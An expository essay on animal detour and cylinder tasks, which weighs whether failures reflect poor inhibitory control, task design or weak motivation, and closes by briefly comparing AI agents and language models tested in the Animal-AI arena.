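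Dewulf and colleagues didn't test a plain clear barrier, so their experiment doesn't show whether visible markings help in general. They left it out partly because plain plastic would also have changed how much of the food the birds could see, and partly because birds' past experience with transparent objects can affect their scores. They also wanted to limit the wild gulls' contact with people.

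Even with black bars painted on the panel, the birds entered the strip in front of it in about three quarters of first trials, so failing to see anything there is unlikely to be the whole problem. But a bird could see the bars and still not know that clear plastic filled the gaps. For chickens the gaps were about a centimetre wide, so a bird might reasonably have expected to get its beak through.

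The birds learned quickly, avoiding the strip 43% of the time by the third trial, up from 24%, and the estimated time to get around fell from 7.4 to 5.0 seconds. The gulls spent less time at the barrier but got no faster overall, going from 9.2 to 12.2 seconds. They had apparently learned to stop pushing at the panel but had not become better at reaching the food. Dewulf and colleagues suggest that fear in the test box may have slowed the gulls, since they were the only wild species and far more of them dropped out.

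Dieter Lukas, who handled the paper's peer review, asked whether the improvement might only reflect slow birds dropping out. In *What is the role of sensory perception in cognitive task performance?* (Lukas, 2025), he gives the example of three birds that take 5 seconds and one that takes 10. If the slow bird leaves after the first trial, the average falls from 6.25 seconds to 5 even though no bird has learned anything. Dropout can't explain the published result, because the researchers excluded the data from those birds for every trial.

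### Animals that already know about clear surfaces

An animal in the cylinder task gets feedback whenever it hits the wall and has ten trials in which to learn, so inexperience with transparent barriers is a poor explanation for errors that continue to the end of the test. Inexperience can still explain a low score, because the usual score averages all ten trials, including the ones in which the animal is still learning. Suppose a bird touches the wall in its first three trials and then goes straight to an open end in the other seven. It scores 70%, while a bird that grew up around glass and made no errors scores 100%, even if the two were equally good at holding back from the fourth trial on. Comparing early trials with late ones would help show whether a low score reflects early errors or persistent ones.

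Goats can keep making errors despite experience with transparent surfaces. In *Motor self-regulation in goats (Capra aegagrus hircus) in a detour-reaching task*, Langbein (2018) gave twenty dwarf goats ten trials with a clear cylinder. The goats had met transparent surfaces in an earlier maze test, and they waited behind a clear door before each trial. They had also taken dry pasta from an opaque cylinder six times in a row. They went correctly to an open end in 62.5% of the clear-cylinder trials, and their accuracy didn't improve significantly with repetition.

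Langbein counted a touch as an error only if it was near the pasta reward, so a goat could explore the edge of the cylinder without failing. In most failed trials, the goat set off towards an open end, changed direction, briefly touched the wall by the pasta and then went around. It evidently knew the route, but the sight of the pasta seems to have diverted it. Extreme hunger is unlikely to be why, since the goats had unlimited hay throughout.

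Langbein concludes that the errors came from a failure of self-regulation. This is more convincing than it would be for birds that improve with every trial, because the goats' accuracy stayed flat. He also argues that the goats must have understood transparency because nearly all of them were correct in about half of their trials or more. This argument is weaker, because a goat that repeated the route it had learned with the opaque cylinder would also be correct. A goat that knows about a flat clear door may also fail to recognise a curved clear wall. The goats were wary at first, taking 34 seconds to get the pasta in the first trial but less than ten from the fourth, so some early touches may have been cautious inspection.

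Results from dogs also suggest that experience doesn't explain every difference. According to van Horik and colleagues, an earlier study found no difference between pet and shelter dogs on the cylinder task, although pet dogs live with windows and glass doors and so might be expected to do better. The pets did better on the A-not-B task, which has no barrier.

### Clear panels in the home pen

Researchers can reduce the problem by giving animals experience with transparent objects before the test. In the gull experiment, each outdoor pen contained three clear panels for at least a week before testing. Each panel was a metre high and half a metre wide, with coloured tape along its sides. The chicks' food was behind opaque barriers, so they also practised going around things every day. The researchers wanted the test to measure inhibitory control without also requiring the birds to learn about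 transparency or how to make a detour.

Most of the gulls still pecked at the clear barrier when they saw fish behind it. Only 14 went around without touching it, and on average the birds spent 10.7 seconds pecking. Complete unfamiliarity with clear plastic can't explain this. A lack of practice at detours can't explain it either, because the birds had eaten from behind opaque barriers in their pens and had a training trial with one in the test box.

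The chicks may not all have learned the same thing from the clear panels. A chick could live beside a panel and seldom touch it, and the panels stood away from the feeding stations, so the birds had little chance to learn that they couldn't reach food through clear plastic. All the chicks had panels, so the experiment can't show how much the panels helped. To measure that, researchers could raise some chicks with panels and some without, give both groups the same practice with opaque barriers, and compare their first trials at a clear one.

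Putting food behind the panels would teach the birds more about the test problem, but it would also let them practise the solution. After enough practice, they might go around the clear barrier out of habit, as the pheasants with the stationary panel may have done. Van Horik and colleagues recommend keeping the number of test trials low for this reason, but accept that animals first need some experience of transparency. Experimenters could provide this experience by letting animals bump into clear panels in many positions with no food behind them, then checking before the test that each animal walks around a clear panel when nothing attractive is on the other side.

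## Tasks that do not fit the animal's senses or body

Asian elephants scored zero on the A-not-B task in the 2014 comparison, which made them look poor at inhibitory control for animals with such large brains. But to pass, an elephant had to watch a person's hands move food from one container to another. In *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) demonstrate inhibitory control in a detour task*, Sydney Hope and colleagues argue that this may have been the wrong test for the species. Asian elephants often rely on smell, hearing and touch more than sight, and they didn't follow human pointing in earlier experiments.

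An elephant that didn't see the food being moved would probably search at A, where it had always found food before. It would score zero, the same as an elephant that saw the move but went back to A out of habit. Experimenters could tell the two apart by hiding food once, in full view, before the animal has found food in any of the containers. If it searches at random even then, its A-not-B score is weak evidence about inhibition.

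This problem affects more than elephants. *Self-control has a social role in primates* uses the 2014 A-not-B scores to argue that only monkeys and apes suppress prepotent responses, because no other group did better than guessing among the three containers. That argument depends on the other animals having seen the food move. The paper also suggests that if non-primates ignored the middle container, they kept returning to the first. But an animal might also return to the first container because it hadn't seen the food move.

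### Crows trained to follow a hand

An experiment tested this explanation by training New Caledonian crows and leaving the A-not-B task unchanged. One group learned to track food that a person moved by hand, while a control group trained on an unrelated choice task that also required inhibitory control. According to *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, the crows trained to track food then did significantly better on the A-not-B task than the control group.

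The control group also had practice at working for food in tests and at holding back, so neither kind of practice is likely to explain the difference. The experiment is good evidence that crows can fail the A-not-B task because they don't follow the hand. It is weaker evidence about how well they can suppress a habit, because tracking practice may have taught the birds to go wherever the hand last left the food. When the food moves to B, that habit would lead them to the right place, and if it is strong it could outweigh a weaker habit of going to A.

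Elephants might also improve with such training, but the crow result doesn't show that they would. *Elephants use human pointing cues* reports that African elephants used pointing to find hidden food from the start, and did as well as two-year-old children when the gestures were visually subtle. The African and Asian species may differ, or the results may differ because of how researchers tested them. Following a point also differs from tracking food between containers, so an elephant could succeed at one and fail at the other.

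### A box to reach around with the trunk

Hope and colleagues designed a detour task for the trunk. They tested eight male and eight female Asian elephants, aged 4 to 60, at the National Elephant Institute in Lampang, Thailand. They mounted a 40-centimetre acrylic box on a tree at each elephant's eye level and fixed a piece of fruit inside. One side of the box was open, and the elephant had to reach around to it. The researchers painted one box black and left another clear. The clear box had five small holes in the front, so the elephant could both see and smell the fruit straight ahead.

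In each of the first two sessions, the elephants had four trials with the black box and then four with the clear one. The opening was at the top in one session and at the bottom in the other. The third session used only the clear box, with the opening on the left, on the right, at the top and at the bottom for four trials each. In the fourth session, the opening moved after every trial. The researchers timed how long each elephant took to put the tip of its trunk into the opening after first touching the box.

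| Change | Average time before | Average time after |
|---|---|---|
| From the last black-box trial to the first clear-box trial | 1.5 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| From the last trial with the opening in one position to the first in a new position | 2.2 seconds | 8.2 seconds |

After the first trial, in which handlers could guide them, every elephant found the opening in under a minute on every trial. Low motivation was not much of a problem, since the researchers used a favoured fruit for each elephant, which it ate at the end of each trial. They did drop a seventeenth elephant, a 64-year-old female, who couldn't do the task and showed little interest in it.

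The clear box didn't slow the elephants down. Hope and colleagues think it more likely that the elephants were repeating the movement they had learned with the black box than that they were very good at holding back. They warn that the clear box may never have tempted the elephants to reach straight ahead. The comparison with pheasants supports this caution. Pheasants with no experience of clear plastic pecked hard at a worm behind it, whereas these elephants, which had probably never met clear plastic either, carried on as before. The elephants did seem to notice the new box, because they kept their trunks inside it for 8.5 seconds on the first clear trial, compared with 5.9 on the trial before.

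The A-not-B task may therefore have been too hard for elephants for reasons unrelated to inhibition, and the clear box may have been too easy. Elephants often rely on smell and touch before sight, so if seeing fruit behind plastic does little to tempt them, they have no direct reach to suppress.

### Searching or holding back

Moving the opening slowed the elephants a lot, and they got faster again over the next few trials. Hope and colleagues take this as evidence that the elephants learned to inhibit a habit of reaching to the old side, but an elephant without that habit would still have to find the new opening. When the opening first appeared on the left or right, no elephant reached straight into it. They don't seem to have located it by sight or smell from a distance, so they probably felt for it or sniffed around after touching the box.

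The elephants could therefore have spent the extra six seconds searching, trying the old side, or both. A better measure of habit would be how often the trunk went back to the old side compared with the other closed sides. In the final session, when the opening moved after every trial, the elephants averaged 4.5 seconds, but this doesn't settle the question because by then they were also more experienced searchers.

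Older elephants took longer than younger ones when the opening moved, but not on their first trials with the clear box. Hope and colleagues suggest that inhibitory control may decline with age. They adjusted for each elephant's time on the previous trial, in case older animals move their trunks more slowly. But by that trial the elephant had already practiced with the opening in its old position, so the adjustment wouldn't remove a difference in how quickly or thoroughly elephants of different ages search. Older elephants also kept their trunks in the box longer after a move, which may mean they explored more. The sample was small and mostly young, so the age effect is only suggestive.

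### When touching is a way of finding out

The elephants reached into the opening without first touching the box in only 78 of the 624 trials that Hope and colleagues analysed. Under the usual cylinder-task rule, which counts any earlier touch as a failure, they would have scored 12.5%, even though they got the fruit every time. Many of the trials used the black box, so no visible food drew the trunk to the wall. An elephant's touch can be part of its search for the opening, so counting every touch as a lapse of inhibition would misrepresent its behaviour.

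Parrots also investigate things by touching them with the beak and tongue. Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017), in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, gave 38 hand-raised parrots ten trials each with a clear cylinder. They expected the parrots to do about as well as ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows, which averaged 96%, but the parrots averaged 45%. The low score was surprising because parrots do well in tests that require waiting for a better reward.

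Weak motivation is a poor explanation for the birds' failures. The reward was a piece of walnut, which all the birds liked and could get only during testing. The birds had gone at least four hours without food. If a bird didn't approach within two minutes, the experimenters repeated the trial, and every trial continued until the bird got the nut. The birds took 5.3 seconds on average to get it, including in the trials that counted as failures.

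The researchers noticed that some touches didn't seem to be attempts to get the nut. They went back to the videos, divided the tube into three equal sections, and counted an error only if the bird first touched the section containing the food.

| Species | Birds | Score if any touch is an error | Score if only touches towards the food are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great green macaw | 9 | 59% | 77% |
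| Blue-throated macaw | 13 | 51% | 67% |
| African grey parrot | 8 | 34% | 35% |
| Blue-headed macaw | 8 | 33% | 36% |

The new rule removed about 44% of the great green macaws' errors but almost none of the African greys'. In the last five trials, every error by a great green macaw was a touch on the tube away from the food. The birds evidently knew how to get the nut by then, and Kabadayi and colleagues suggest they were exploring the tube or bored with it.

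The rescored figures shouldn't be added to the old species ranking. The researchers adopted the new rule after seeing the birds' behaviour, and the 2014 comparison didn't separate touches in this way. Some of the touches counted against jackdaws and New Caledonian crows also looked exploratory, so those species' scores might also rise under the new rule.

### Why the other parrots kept reaching for the nut

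Most errors by African greys and blue-headed macaws were direct attempts to reach the food, so exploration explains little of their poor performance. All sixteen birds were about a year old, and their inhibitory control may not have finished developing. The researchers found no overall effect of age, but this doesn't rule out immaturity, because these two species, which scored lowest, included no older birds for comparison.

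Learning is a better-supported explanation for part of the low scores. All four species improved over the ten trials, and the great green macaws were almost perfect from about the sixth. Unfamiliarity with clear surfaces is less likely to explain the parrots' early errors, since they had spent two months in daily tests with people behind a clear panel.

Kabadayi and colleagues suggest that the parrots may have needed more practice with the opaque cylinder before they could apply the same solution to a clear one. They also cite an experiment in which low serotonin in the prefrontal cortex made marmosets worse at a detour task while they were learning it, but not afterwards. If the same applies to parrots, the cylinder task may measure inhibition only in the early trials, before a bird has learned what to do. The researchers also allow that parrots may be poor at holding back a direct reach,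 perhaps because particular brain regions differ from those of crows.

### Hands, beaks, trunks and the size of the tube

Different animals can face the same clear wall with food behind it and need quite different movements to reach the food. An ape can keep looking at the food while it moves its hand to the end of a tube. A bird has to move its head to move its beak, so it must look away from the front of the tube before putting its head inside. An elephant smells and grips with its trunk, so moving the trunk towards fruit also gives it more information about where the fruit is.

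The elephant experiment shows that the movement a task requires can itself affect performance. The elephants took longer to get into the box, and longer once inside to get the fruit, when the opening was at the bottom than when it was at the top. If researchers had tested one species only with the top opening and another only with the bottom opening, they could easily have mistaken the resulting difference for a difference in inhibitory control.

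Scaling the apparatus to the animal helps, but it can introduce other differences. In the parrot experiment, the great green and blue-throated macaws had tubes about 1.4 times as long as they were wide. The African greys and blue-headed macaws, which scored lowest, had tubes twice as long as they were wide (10 by 5 centimetres). A narrow tube puts the food closer behind the wall, and in other detour tasks, animals find it harder to turn away from food that is close. The shape of the tube might explain part of the gap between the parrots, although we can't separate its effect from those of species and age.

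The evidence for an effect of size is more direct in cats. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation: Not Brain but Material Size Matters* reports that cats can match the best-scoring species on the cylinder task. A species' score with one size of tube may therefore not hold for another.

### Why apes fail with swinging doors

Great apes score close to 100% on the cylinder task but only about 24% on the swing-door task, which Loyant and colleagues describe as a variant of it. An ape that pushes the door in front of the food loses the food. To get it, the ape has to open the other door and reach the food from behind.

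Unlike the wall of a tube, a door moves when an ape pushes it. Pushing a door is normally a sensible way to reach something behind it, so an ape might push the wrong door without any failure of restraint. To avoid the mistake, it has to know that the door will knock the food away and see that it can reach the food through an opening with nothing directly behind it. An ape that knows all this may still find it hard to resist the nearer door.

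Animals practise the solution to the cylinder task before they are tested. For a fairer comparison, experimenters could first let apes work the swinging doors and learn what each one does to an object behind it. If the apes' scores then rose close to their cylinder scores, most of their earlier errors probably came from not understanding the doors. If they still pushed the baited door, poor inhibition would be a more convincing explanation. In either case, an ape that pushes the door in front of the food is plainly trying to get it.

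### When a redesigned test is fair

If researchers keep changing a test until a species passes, a sceptic could object that the pass means little, partly because it may be due to luck. Suppose a species lacks the ability, but each version of the test has an independent 5% chance of producing an apparent pass. The chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, with five versions and about 40% with ten. Researchers can reduce this risk by reporting every version they try and repeating a successful one with new animals.

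Animals can also pass a new version of a task because it removes the difficulty it is supposed to test. This is the main worry about the elephants and the clear box. Hope and colleagues could check how tempting the box is by giving it to elephants that have never practised with the black one. If these elephants first push their trunks at the holes in the front, the box does trigger a direct reach, which trained elephants must inhibit to go to the opening. If they instead feel all over the box, success after training is weak evidence of inhibition.

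The redesign should also start from a specific explanation of why the old test was unsuitable, one that researchers can test separately. In the crow experiment, the proposed explanation was that birds fail the A-not-B task because they can't follow a hand. If so, training them to follow one should help more than other training, and it did. Simply making the task easier would not have tested that explanation.

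It also helps to give both versions to a species that passes the old one. If the new version raises every species' score by the same amount, it may just be easier. If it helps elephants much more than apes, that is better evidence that the old version suited elephants badly. This comparison only works if neither species scores close to 100% on the old version, since apes with near-perfect scores would have little room to improve.

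Extra cues can give away the answer, so researchers need to check for those as well. In the elephant experiment, the smell of fruit from the open side could have led the trunk straight there. Hope and colleagues tested this by moving the opening to a side where the elephants had never encountered it, and none went directly to it. If researchers want to ignore exploratory touches when scoring, they should define them before the test and apply the same definition to every species.

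To show that animals didn't fail the old version because of weak motivation, experimenters should give the same animals both versions, with the same food and similar hunger, and vary the order. Offering free food between trials would show whether the animals still had an appetite. An animal that takes the free food but passes only one version clearly wants the reward, so something about the version it failed must be stopping it. The elephant results from 2014 and 2026 support a less firm conclusion because they come from separate experiments, in which the food and the animals' hunger may have differed as well as the task.

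## What a failed detour shows about whether a goal is present

Concluding that an animal didn't want food because it failed to get around a fence assumes that it would have gone around if it had wanted the food. That assumption holds only if the animal is able to make the detour and knows that the food is there and that the path leads to it. The philosopher Bennett (1991) makes the general point in *How to read minds in behavior*: "Behaviour shows what the animal wants only if we know what it thinks."

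Psychologists have more often concluded the opposite from the same failures, that the animal wanted the reward but lacked the ability to get it. Regolin and colleagues note that textbooks cited chicks' failures in detour tasks as evidence that chicks are poor at forming mental maps. That view is hard to reconcile with the correct first turns that chicks made in Regolin and colleagues' own study.

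A failed detour trial doesn't show whether the animal lacked the ability or didn't want the reward. We can infer either explanation only by assuming the other is false, and the failure alone doesn't justify that assumption.

### Bayes' rule with invented numbers

Suppose an experimenter is unsure whether an animal has the goal of getting the food behind a barrier. Let G mean that it has this goal and F that it fails to get around. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the goal after a failure:

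P(G | F) = P(F | G) P(G) / [P(F | G) P(G) + P(F | not G) P(not G)]

P(G) is the probability, before the trial, that the animal has the goal, and P(F | G) is the probability that an animal with the goal fails. Let P(G) be 0.5. If an animal without the goal wanders around the barrier by chance 5% of the time, it fails 95% of the time.

If the detour is so hard that an animal with the goal succeeds only 10% of the time, then

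P(G | F) = (0.90 × 0.5) / (0.90 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.49

The failure barely changes the probability that the animal wants the food, because nearly every animal fails whether or not it wants it. If an animal with the goal would succeed 95% of the time, its chance of failing would be 0.05 instead of 0.90, and a failure would lower the probability that the goal is present to 0.05.

| Success rate of animals with the goal | Probability of the goal after a failure | Probability of the goal after a success |
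|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The conclusion also depends on the starting probability that the goal is present. An experimenter who has withheld food overnight has good reason to set it well above 0.5. If it starts at 0.95, a failure on the easy detour lowers it only to 0.5, and a failure on the hard one leaves it at about 0.95.

Repeating the hard test adds little evidence, because an animal that can't find the route will probably fail every time for the same reason. Even if the trials were independent, ten failures in a row would lower the probability that the goal is present only from 0.5 to 0.37.

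The calculation also treats the goal as either present or absent, but desire varies in strength, and a strong desire can make a detour harder by speeding up the direct reach, as in the race model. If animals that want the food strongly succeed 40% of the time and those that want it mildly succeed 70% of the time, a failure doubles the odds that the desire was strong rather than mild.

Regolin and colleagues found that female chicks reached the imprinted object faster than males in the first two trials, when males were more likely to freeze, but more slowly in the last four. They suggest that females are more strongly drawn to companions, which made it harder for them to leave the direct route. Only ten chicks completed this experiment, so the evidence is slight, but their explanation shows why a slow detour need not mean a weak goal.

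### Pressing, searching and staying away

An experimenter can learn more by recording how an animal fails. Suppose that on the hard detour, 60% of animals with the goal press against the barrier without getting around it, compared with 2% of animals without the goal. Starting again from 0.5, the probability of the goal after seeing an animal press is

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.02) ≈ 0.97

Here is a full set of invented outcomes for the same detour:

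| What the animal does | With the goal | Without the goal | Probability of the goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets around | 10% | 5% | 0.67 |
| Presses against the barrier and fails | 60% | 2% | 0.97 |
| Approaches but neither presses nor gets around | 20% | 13% | 0.61 |
| Never approaches | 10% | 80% | 0.11 |

Here, pressing against the barrier and failing is better evidence that an animal wants the food than getting around the barrier, because few of the animals that want the food can reach it. A pass-or-fail score would combine the last three rows into a single value of 0.49.

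In the gull experiment in *Unpacking response Inhibition in animals*, 14 of 120 gulls went around the clear barrier without touching it, and 79 touched it before getting around. Six touched it but never got around, and 21 neither touched it nor ate the fish behind it. The last two groups both failed to get the fish, but only the six had visibly tried. The researchers left the 21 out of the analysis because they wanted birds that had shown some motivation.

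Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, made hungry chicks fail by changing how their food moved. He tested 40 chicks in a straight runway, where a device moved a food cup in the same direction as the chick. For 20 chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did, so they could reach it only by walking away from it and letting it catch up. For the other 20, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so they could reach it by walking towards it but had to walk farther than usual. For half of each group, the chick's visible surroundings moved with the cup.

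The chicks that had to walk away reached the food within a minute in 22% of trials when their surroundings moved and 35% when only the cup did. The comparison groups succeeded in 94% and 99%. The first group usually chased the cup down the runway, even after ten days of testing. When Hershberger turned the device off, the same chicks walked to the stationary cup in 97% and 100% of trials. They were just as hungry and the runway was the same, so lack of interest in the food can't explain their earlier failures.

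How strongly pressing or chasing is evidence of a goal depends on the alternative explanation, since James's iron filings press too. If "without the goal" includes animals that a fixed reaction draws towards food, those animals might also press 60% of the time, and seeing an animal press would then leave the probability that it has the goal at 0.5.

The psychologists Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, use a stricter idea of purposeful action, in which an animal acts because it desires an outcome and believes the action will bring it about. They describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal was followed by food, and pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. The bird gradually stopped pecking, so food followed the signal again, and the bird resumed pecking. It completed this cycle twice in 40 trials.

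If a pigeon pecked because it believed pecking produced food, it should not start again just after getting food by holding back. A chicken pushing at a fence may likewise be drawn to the food without believing that pushing will get it there. Pushing is therefore good evidence of motivation but weaker evidence of a purpose in Heyes and Dickinson's sense.

If an animal never approaches, there is more reason to doubt that it wants the food, though fear can also keep it away. In the table above, 10% of animals with the goal and 80% of those without it stay away, so an animal that stays away has a 0.11 probability of having the goal. If an unfamiliar box frightened enough animals with the goal to raise their rate to 50%, and the other rate stayed at 80%, that probability would be 0.38.

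### Testing the appetite and the route separately

The simplest check is to put free food beside the apparatus, as van Horik and colleagues did when they gave pheasants a free worm. In *Measuring self-control in a wild songbird using a spatial discounting task*, the experimenters put a mealworm beside an opaque barrier for the first two habituation trials with toutouwai. An animal that eats there has an appetite and isn't too afraid to approach the apparatus. But taking free food requires almost no effort, so an animal can eat it and still be unwilling to walk around a wall for more.

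An opaque version of the barrier is a more demanding check, because the animal has to make the same journey. If it does, it knows the route, can carry out the movement and wants the food enough to make the trip. A version with no barrier gives a baseline for speed. An anonymous reviewer of Dewulf and colleagues' research plan (peer review handled by Lukas) suggested this baseline because some species may be slow to approach food even when nothing is in the way.

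The results are most useful in combination:

| Free food | Opaque barrier | Clear barrier | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats it | Goes around | Presses and fails | Can't hold back, or doesn't recognise the clear wall |
| Eats it | Presses and fails | Presses and fails | Can't find or follow the route |
| Eats it | Walks away | Walks away | Can't find the route, or doesn't want the food enough for the trip |
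| Ignores it | Stays away | Stays away | Doesn't want the food, or is afraid |

An animal's appetite can also fade during a session. Hargrave, Bray and colleagues (2026) address this in *Cognitive Assessment for Neuropsychological Impairments in Dogs (CANID)*, using a set of tests for ageing pet dogs that includes a cylinder task. Before testing, they offered each dog free food, and they collected no data from three dogs that hesitated to eat it or from six that stayed fearful. They also moved a cotton ball in front of each dog to check that the dog could see. Each dog then had five trials with an opaque cylinder, open at one end, and four with a clear one.

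If a dog touched the clear cylinder but didn't get the treat within 20 seconds, the experimenters led it to the opening and let it eat. If it neither touched the cylinder nor got the treat, they recorded "no response", which didn't count as an error. They then gave the dog a "motivator trial", with a treat in a bowl in front of the cylinder, and repeated the trial it had ignored. They stopped the task after four non-responses, which happened with four dogs.

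The motivator trials were meant to keep the dogs willing to take part, but they can also help explain why a dog didn't respond. A dog that eats from the bowl and then ignores the cylinder again probably hasn't lost its appetite. However, if a dog didn't set off after three release cues, its handler nudged it forward from behind, so some dogs that would otherwise have stayed put may have ended up with a scored response.

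Leaving out non-responses makes sense for Hargrave and colleagues because they wanted to measure ability. But non-responses may be the best evidence that a dog doesn't have the goal, so anyone testing for the goal should include them.

Hargrave and colleagues leave trials with no response unscored, but other researchers call them failures. In *Inflammation from mild COVID-19 results in persistent neurological and behavioral changes*, macaques reached for a reward in a clear box with one open side. They had unlimited time as long as they kept trying, and a trial counted as a failure only after three minutes with no response. None of the monkeys failed by this rule, however often they hit the wall.

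Time scores can hide whether a bird failed because of limited ability or weak motivation. Dewulf and colleagues originally planned to give any bird that didn't get around the barrier the maximum time, 135 seconds. A reviewer objected that such a bird might be unmotivated, stressed or distracted, and recommended analysing success separately from time. If three birds get around in 10 seconds each and a fourth sits in a corner, the original plan gives an average of about 41 seconds, which makes an easy barrier look hard.

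Repeating an easy test at the end of a session is another way to detect fading motivation. Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, describe a memory test in which marmosets searched for food without a delay both before and after a series of trials with delays. The marmosets beat chance both times but did worse the second time. They could still do the task, so Schubiger and colleagues suggest that they were no longer fully motivated. If an animal fails a hard detour and then does worse than before on an easy one, reduced motivation may explain part of its failure on the hard one.

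### Changing what the reward is worth

If an animal fails because it doesn't care much about the reward, a better reward should help. *What animals do not do or fail to find* describes a test of patience in which Alexandra Rosati and colleagues let people and chimpanzees choose between a small amount of food now and a larger amount after two minutes. The chimpanzees waited in 70% of their choices and the people in only 20%. People waited more often when the researchers offered them money instead of food. They had been able to wait in the food test too, but the extra food wasn't worth two minutes to them.

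An opaque barrier suits this test better than a clear one, because a better reward behind a clear wall may also trigger a stronger direct reach. An experimenter could hide a favourite food behind the opaque barrier in some trials and an ordinary food in others, keeping the route the same and mixing the order. An animal that reliably goes around for the favourite food can make the detour, so if it ignores the ordinary food, it probably doesn't want that food enough.

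The experimenter could instead lower a food's value by letting the animal eat its fill beforehand, or change what the animal needs. Heyes and Dickinson warn that an animal may not respond to such a change even if it is acting for the reward. In experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Gerard Dawson, rats learned to work for sugar solution while hungry and were then made thirsty. The switch changed how they worked only if they had previously consumed the sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. The other rats hadn't yet learned how much the solution was worth to them when thirsty.

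Small samples can also hide an effect. *Beyond the null* cites a review in which only 10–20% of animal behaviour studies had more than an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If six animals detour equally often for two foods, they may still value one more than the other.

### Whether inability can excuse any failure

Explaining failures by limited ability may seem to make it impossible to show that an animal lacks a goal. Whenever the animal fails, someone can say that it wanted the reward but couldn't see the barrier, find the route or stop reaching. If no failure could count against the goal, we couldn't use the goal to predict how the animal will behave.

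Psychologists have had a similar argument about ability, in which they distinguish *competence*, what an animal can do, from *performance*, what it does in a particular test. In the 1980s, Euan Macphail used this kind of distinction to propose that vertebrate species don't differ in intelligence. He argued that differences in their scores could come from how well a task suits each species' senses, movements and motivation.

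*Macphail (1987) Revisited* (Zentall, 2021) gives an example that supports Macphail. Monkeys learned to pick the rewarded object from one pair after another. After about 60 pairs, they chose correctly on the second try about 98% of the time. Rats given a similar series reached only about 75% after 78 pairs. But when other researchers used smells instead of visible objects, rats improved much faster and rivalled the monkeys. Zentall still asks how experimenters can know they have found the best conditions for a species, since someone can always suggest another change to the test.

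Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, accept that researchers often can't tell why an animal failed and can't try every variation of a task. They still think species differ in intelligence, and recommend first giving animals a simpler task that requires everything the test does except the ability being studied. For example, several mammals can find food after watching it move behind a screen, but fail when it moves inside a closed container. They evidently see the food, want it and can search for it, so a lack of any of these is much less likely to explain the failure.

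Heyes and Dickinson make the corresponding criticism of claims about desires and beliefs. They accept that no single experiment can refute such a claim, since the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing, as with the thirsty rats. But they think people so readily explain behaviour by desires and beliefs, even in sunflowers that turn towards light, that researchers "cannot afford to be too cautious" about rejecting these explanations. Anyone who proposes one should be able to describe results that would count against it.

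Explaining a failure by inability can meet this demand because experimenters can test whether the animal has the ability. Suppose an experimenter starts with a probability of 0.5 that an animal has the goal and 0.5 that it has the ability. An able animal with the goal succeeds 95% of the time, an unable one with the goal 10%, and any animal without the goal 5%. One failure lowers the probability of the goal to 0.33 and the probability of the ability to 0.35, because the experimenter can't yet tell which is missing.

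Now suppose the probability that the animal has the ability is already 0.95 because it passed separate tests. The same failure then lowers the probability that it has the goal from 0.5 to 0.09. Someone who still believes the animal has the goal can say it lacked the ability, but has to explain why it passed those tests.

Evidence about whether an animal was able to make a detour has to be independent of its failure to make it. Inferring inability from the failure itself is circular, as is inferring ability from the species' reputation for cleverness. The best evidence of ability is that the same animal recently made the same detour for something else.

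Even a small change to the task can make the comparison unreliable. Bastos and Taylor describe apes that had to use a tool to get food out of a tube without letting the food fall into a trap. The apes learned much faster when they could pull the food towards them than when they had to push it away. Even if an ape had passed the pulling version, failing the pushing version would therefore be weak evidence that it didn't want the food. Ability can also change within a session, as with the pet dog that "choked" when Bray's team began the high-excitement trials. To allow for this, experimenters should mix the trials that measure ability with the ones that test the goal.

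Suppose a dog goes around an opaque panel for sausage in 19 of 20 trials but for kibble in only 2 of 20, with the two foods in random order. It sees the experimenter hide the food each time and shows no fear, but when it fails to get the kibble, it walks away without searching. These failures are evidence against the dog having the goal of getting the kibble, because the sausage trials show that it can make the detour. If it eats kibble from a bowl at its feet, it still wants kibble a little, but not enough to walk around a panel.

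## AI agents in detour and maze tests

An AI agent has no appetite, so researchers have to give it a goal in some other way. They train some agents with a numerical reward over millions of steps, and they tell agents built on language models where to go. Both kinds can get stuck at walls, and their failures are as hard to interpret as an animal's. A language model may not pursue the goal in its instructions, just as an animal that has missed a meal may still not want the food on offer.

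### Animal tests in a simulated arena

Animal-AI, first released in 2019, is a simulated laboratory for giving AI agents tests modelled on animal experiments. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version. The agent is a ball one unit wide in a square arena 40 units across. It receives a first-person view, and at each time step it can stay still, move forward or back, turn six degrees, or move and turn at once. Green and yellow balls serve as food. The agent loses a little reward with every step, which the designers compare to withholding food from an animal before a test. Walls and tunnels come in opaque and transparent versions, so researchers can build barrier tasks and cylinder tasks.

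The environment has 900 tasks in ten levels. In the first level, food is in the open, and in the third, obstacles are in the way. Voudouris and colleagues trained two learning programs, PPO and Dreamer-v3, for 25 million steps on a selection of these tasks. Dreamer-v3 did better than randomly acting agents on the level with food in the open, but not on the level with obstacles. An animal with these results would have passed the free-food check and failed the detour, so indifference to the reward is a poor explanation for Dreamer-v3's failures.

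Dreamer-v3 would have placed 25th of 64 in the 2019 competition that used these tasks, and PPO would have placed 61st, just below a random agent. A third agent, which followed hand-written rules and learned nothing, would have placed 27th. Its rules were roughly to head for food and, if stuck, to push forward to the left or right at random until it was moving again. Children aged 6 to 10 did significantly better overall than the best competition entries, although the top two entries beat them at collecting food in the open.

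In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested three language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) in the same arena, on 40 tasks that 59 children had already played. The models solved some tasks in the first two levels but few beyond that, and the children did better at every level.

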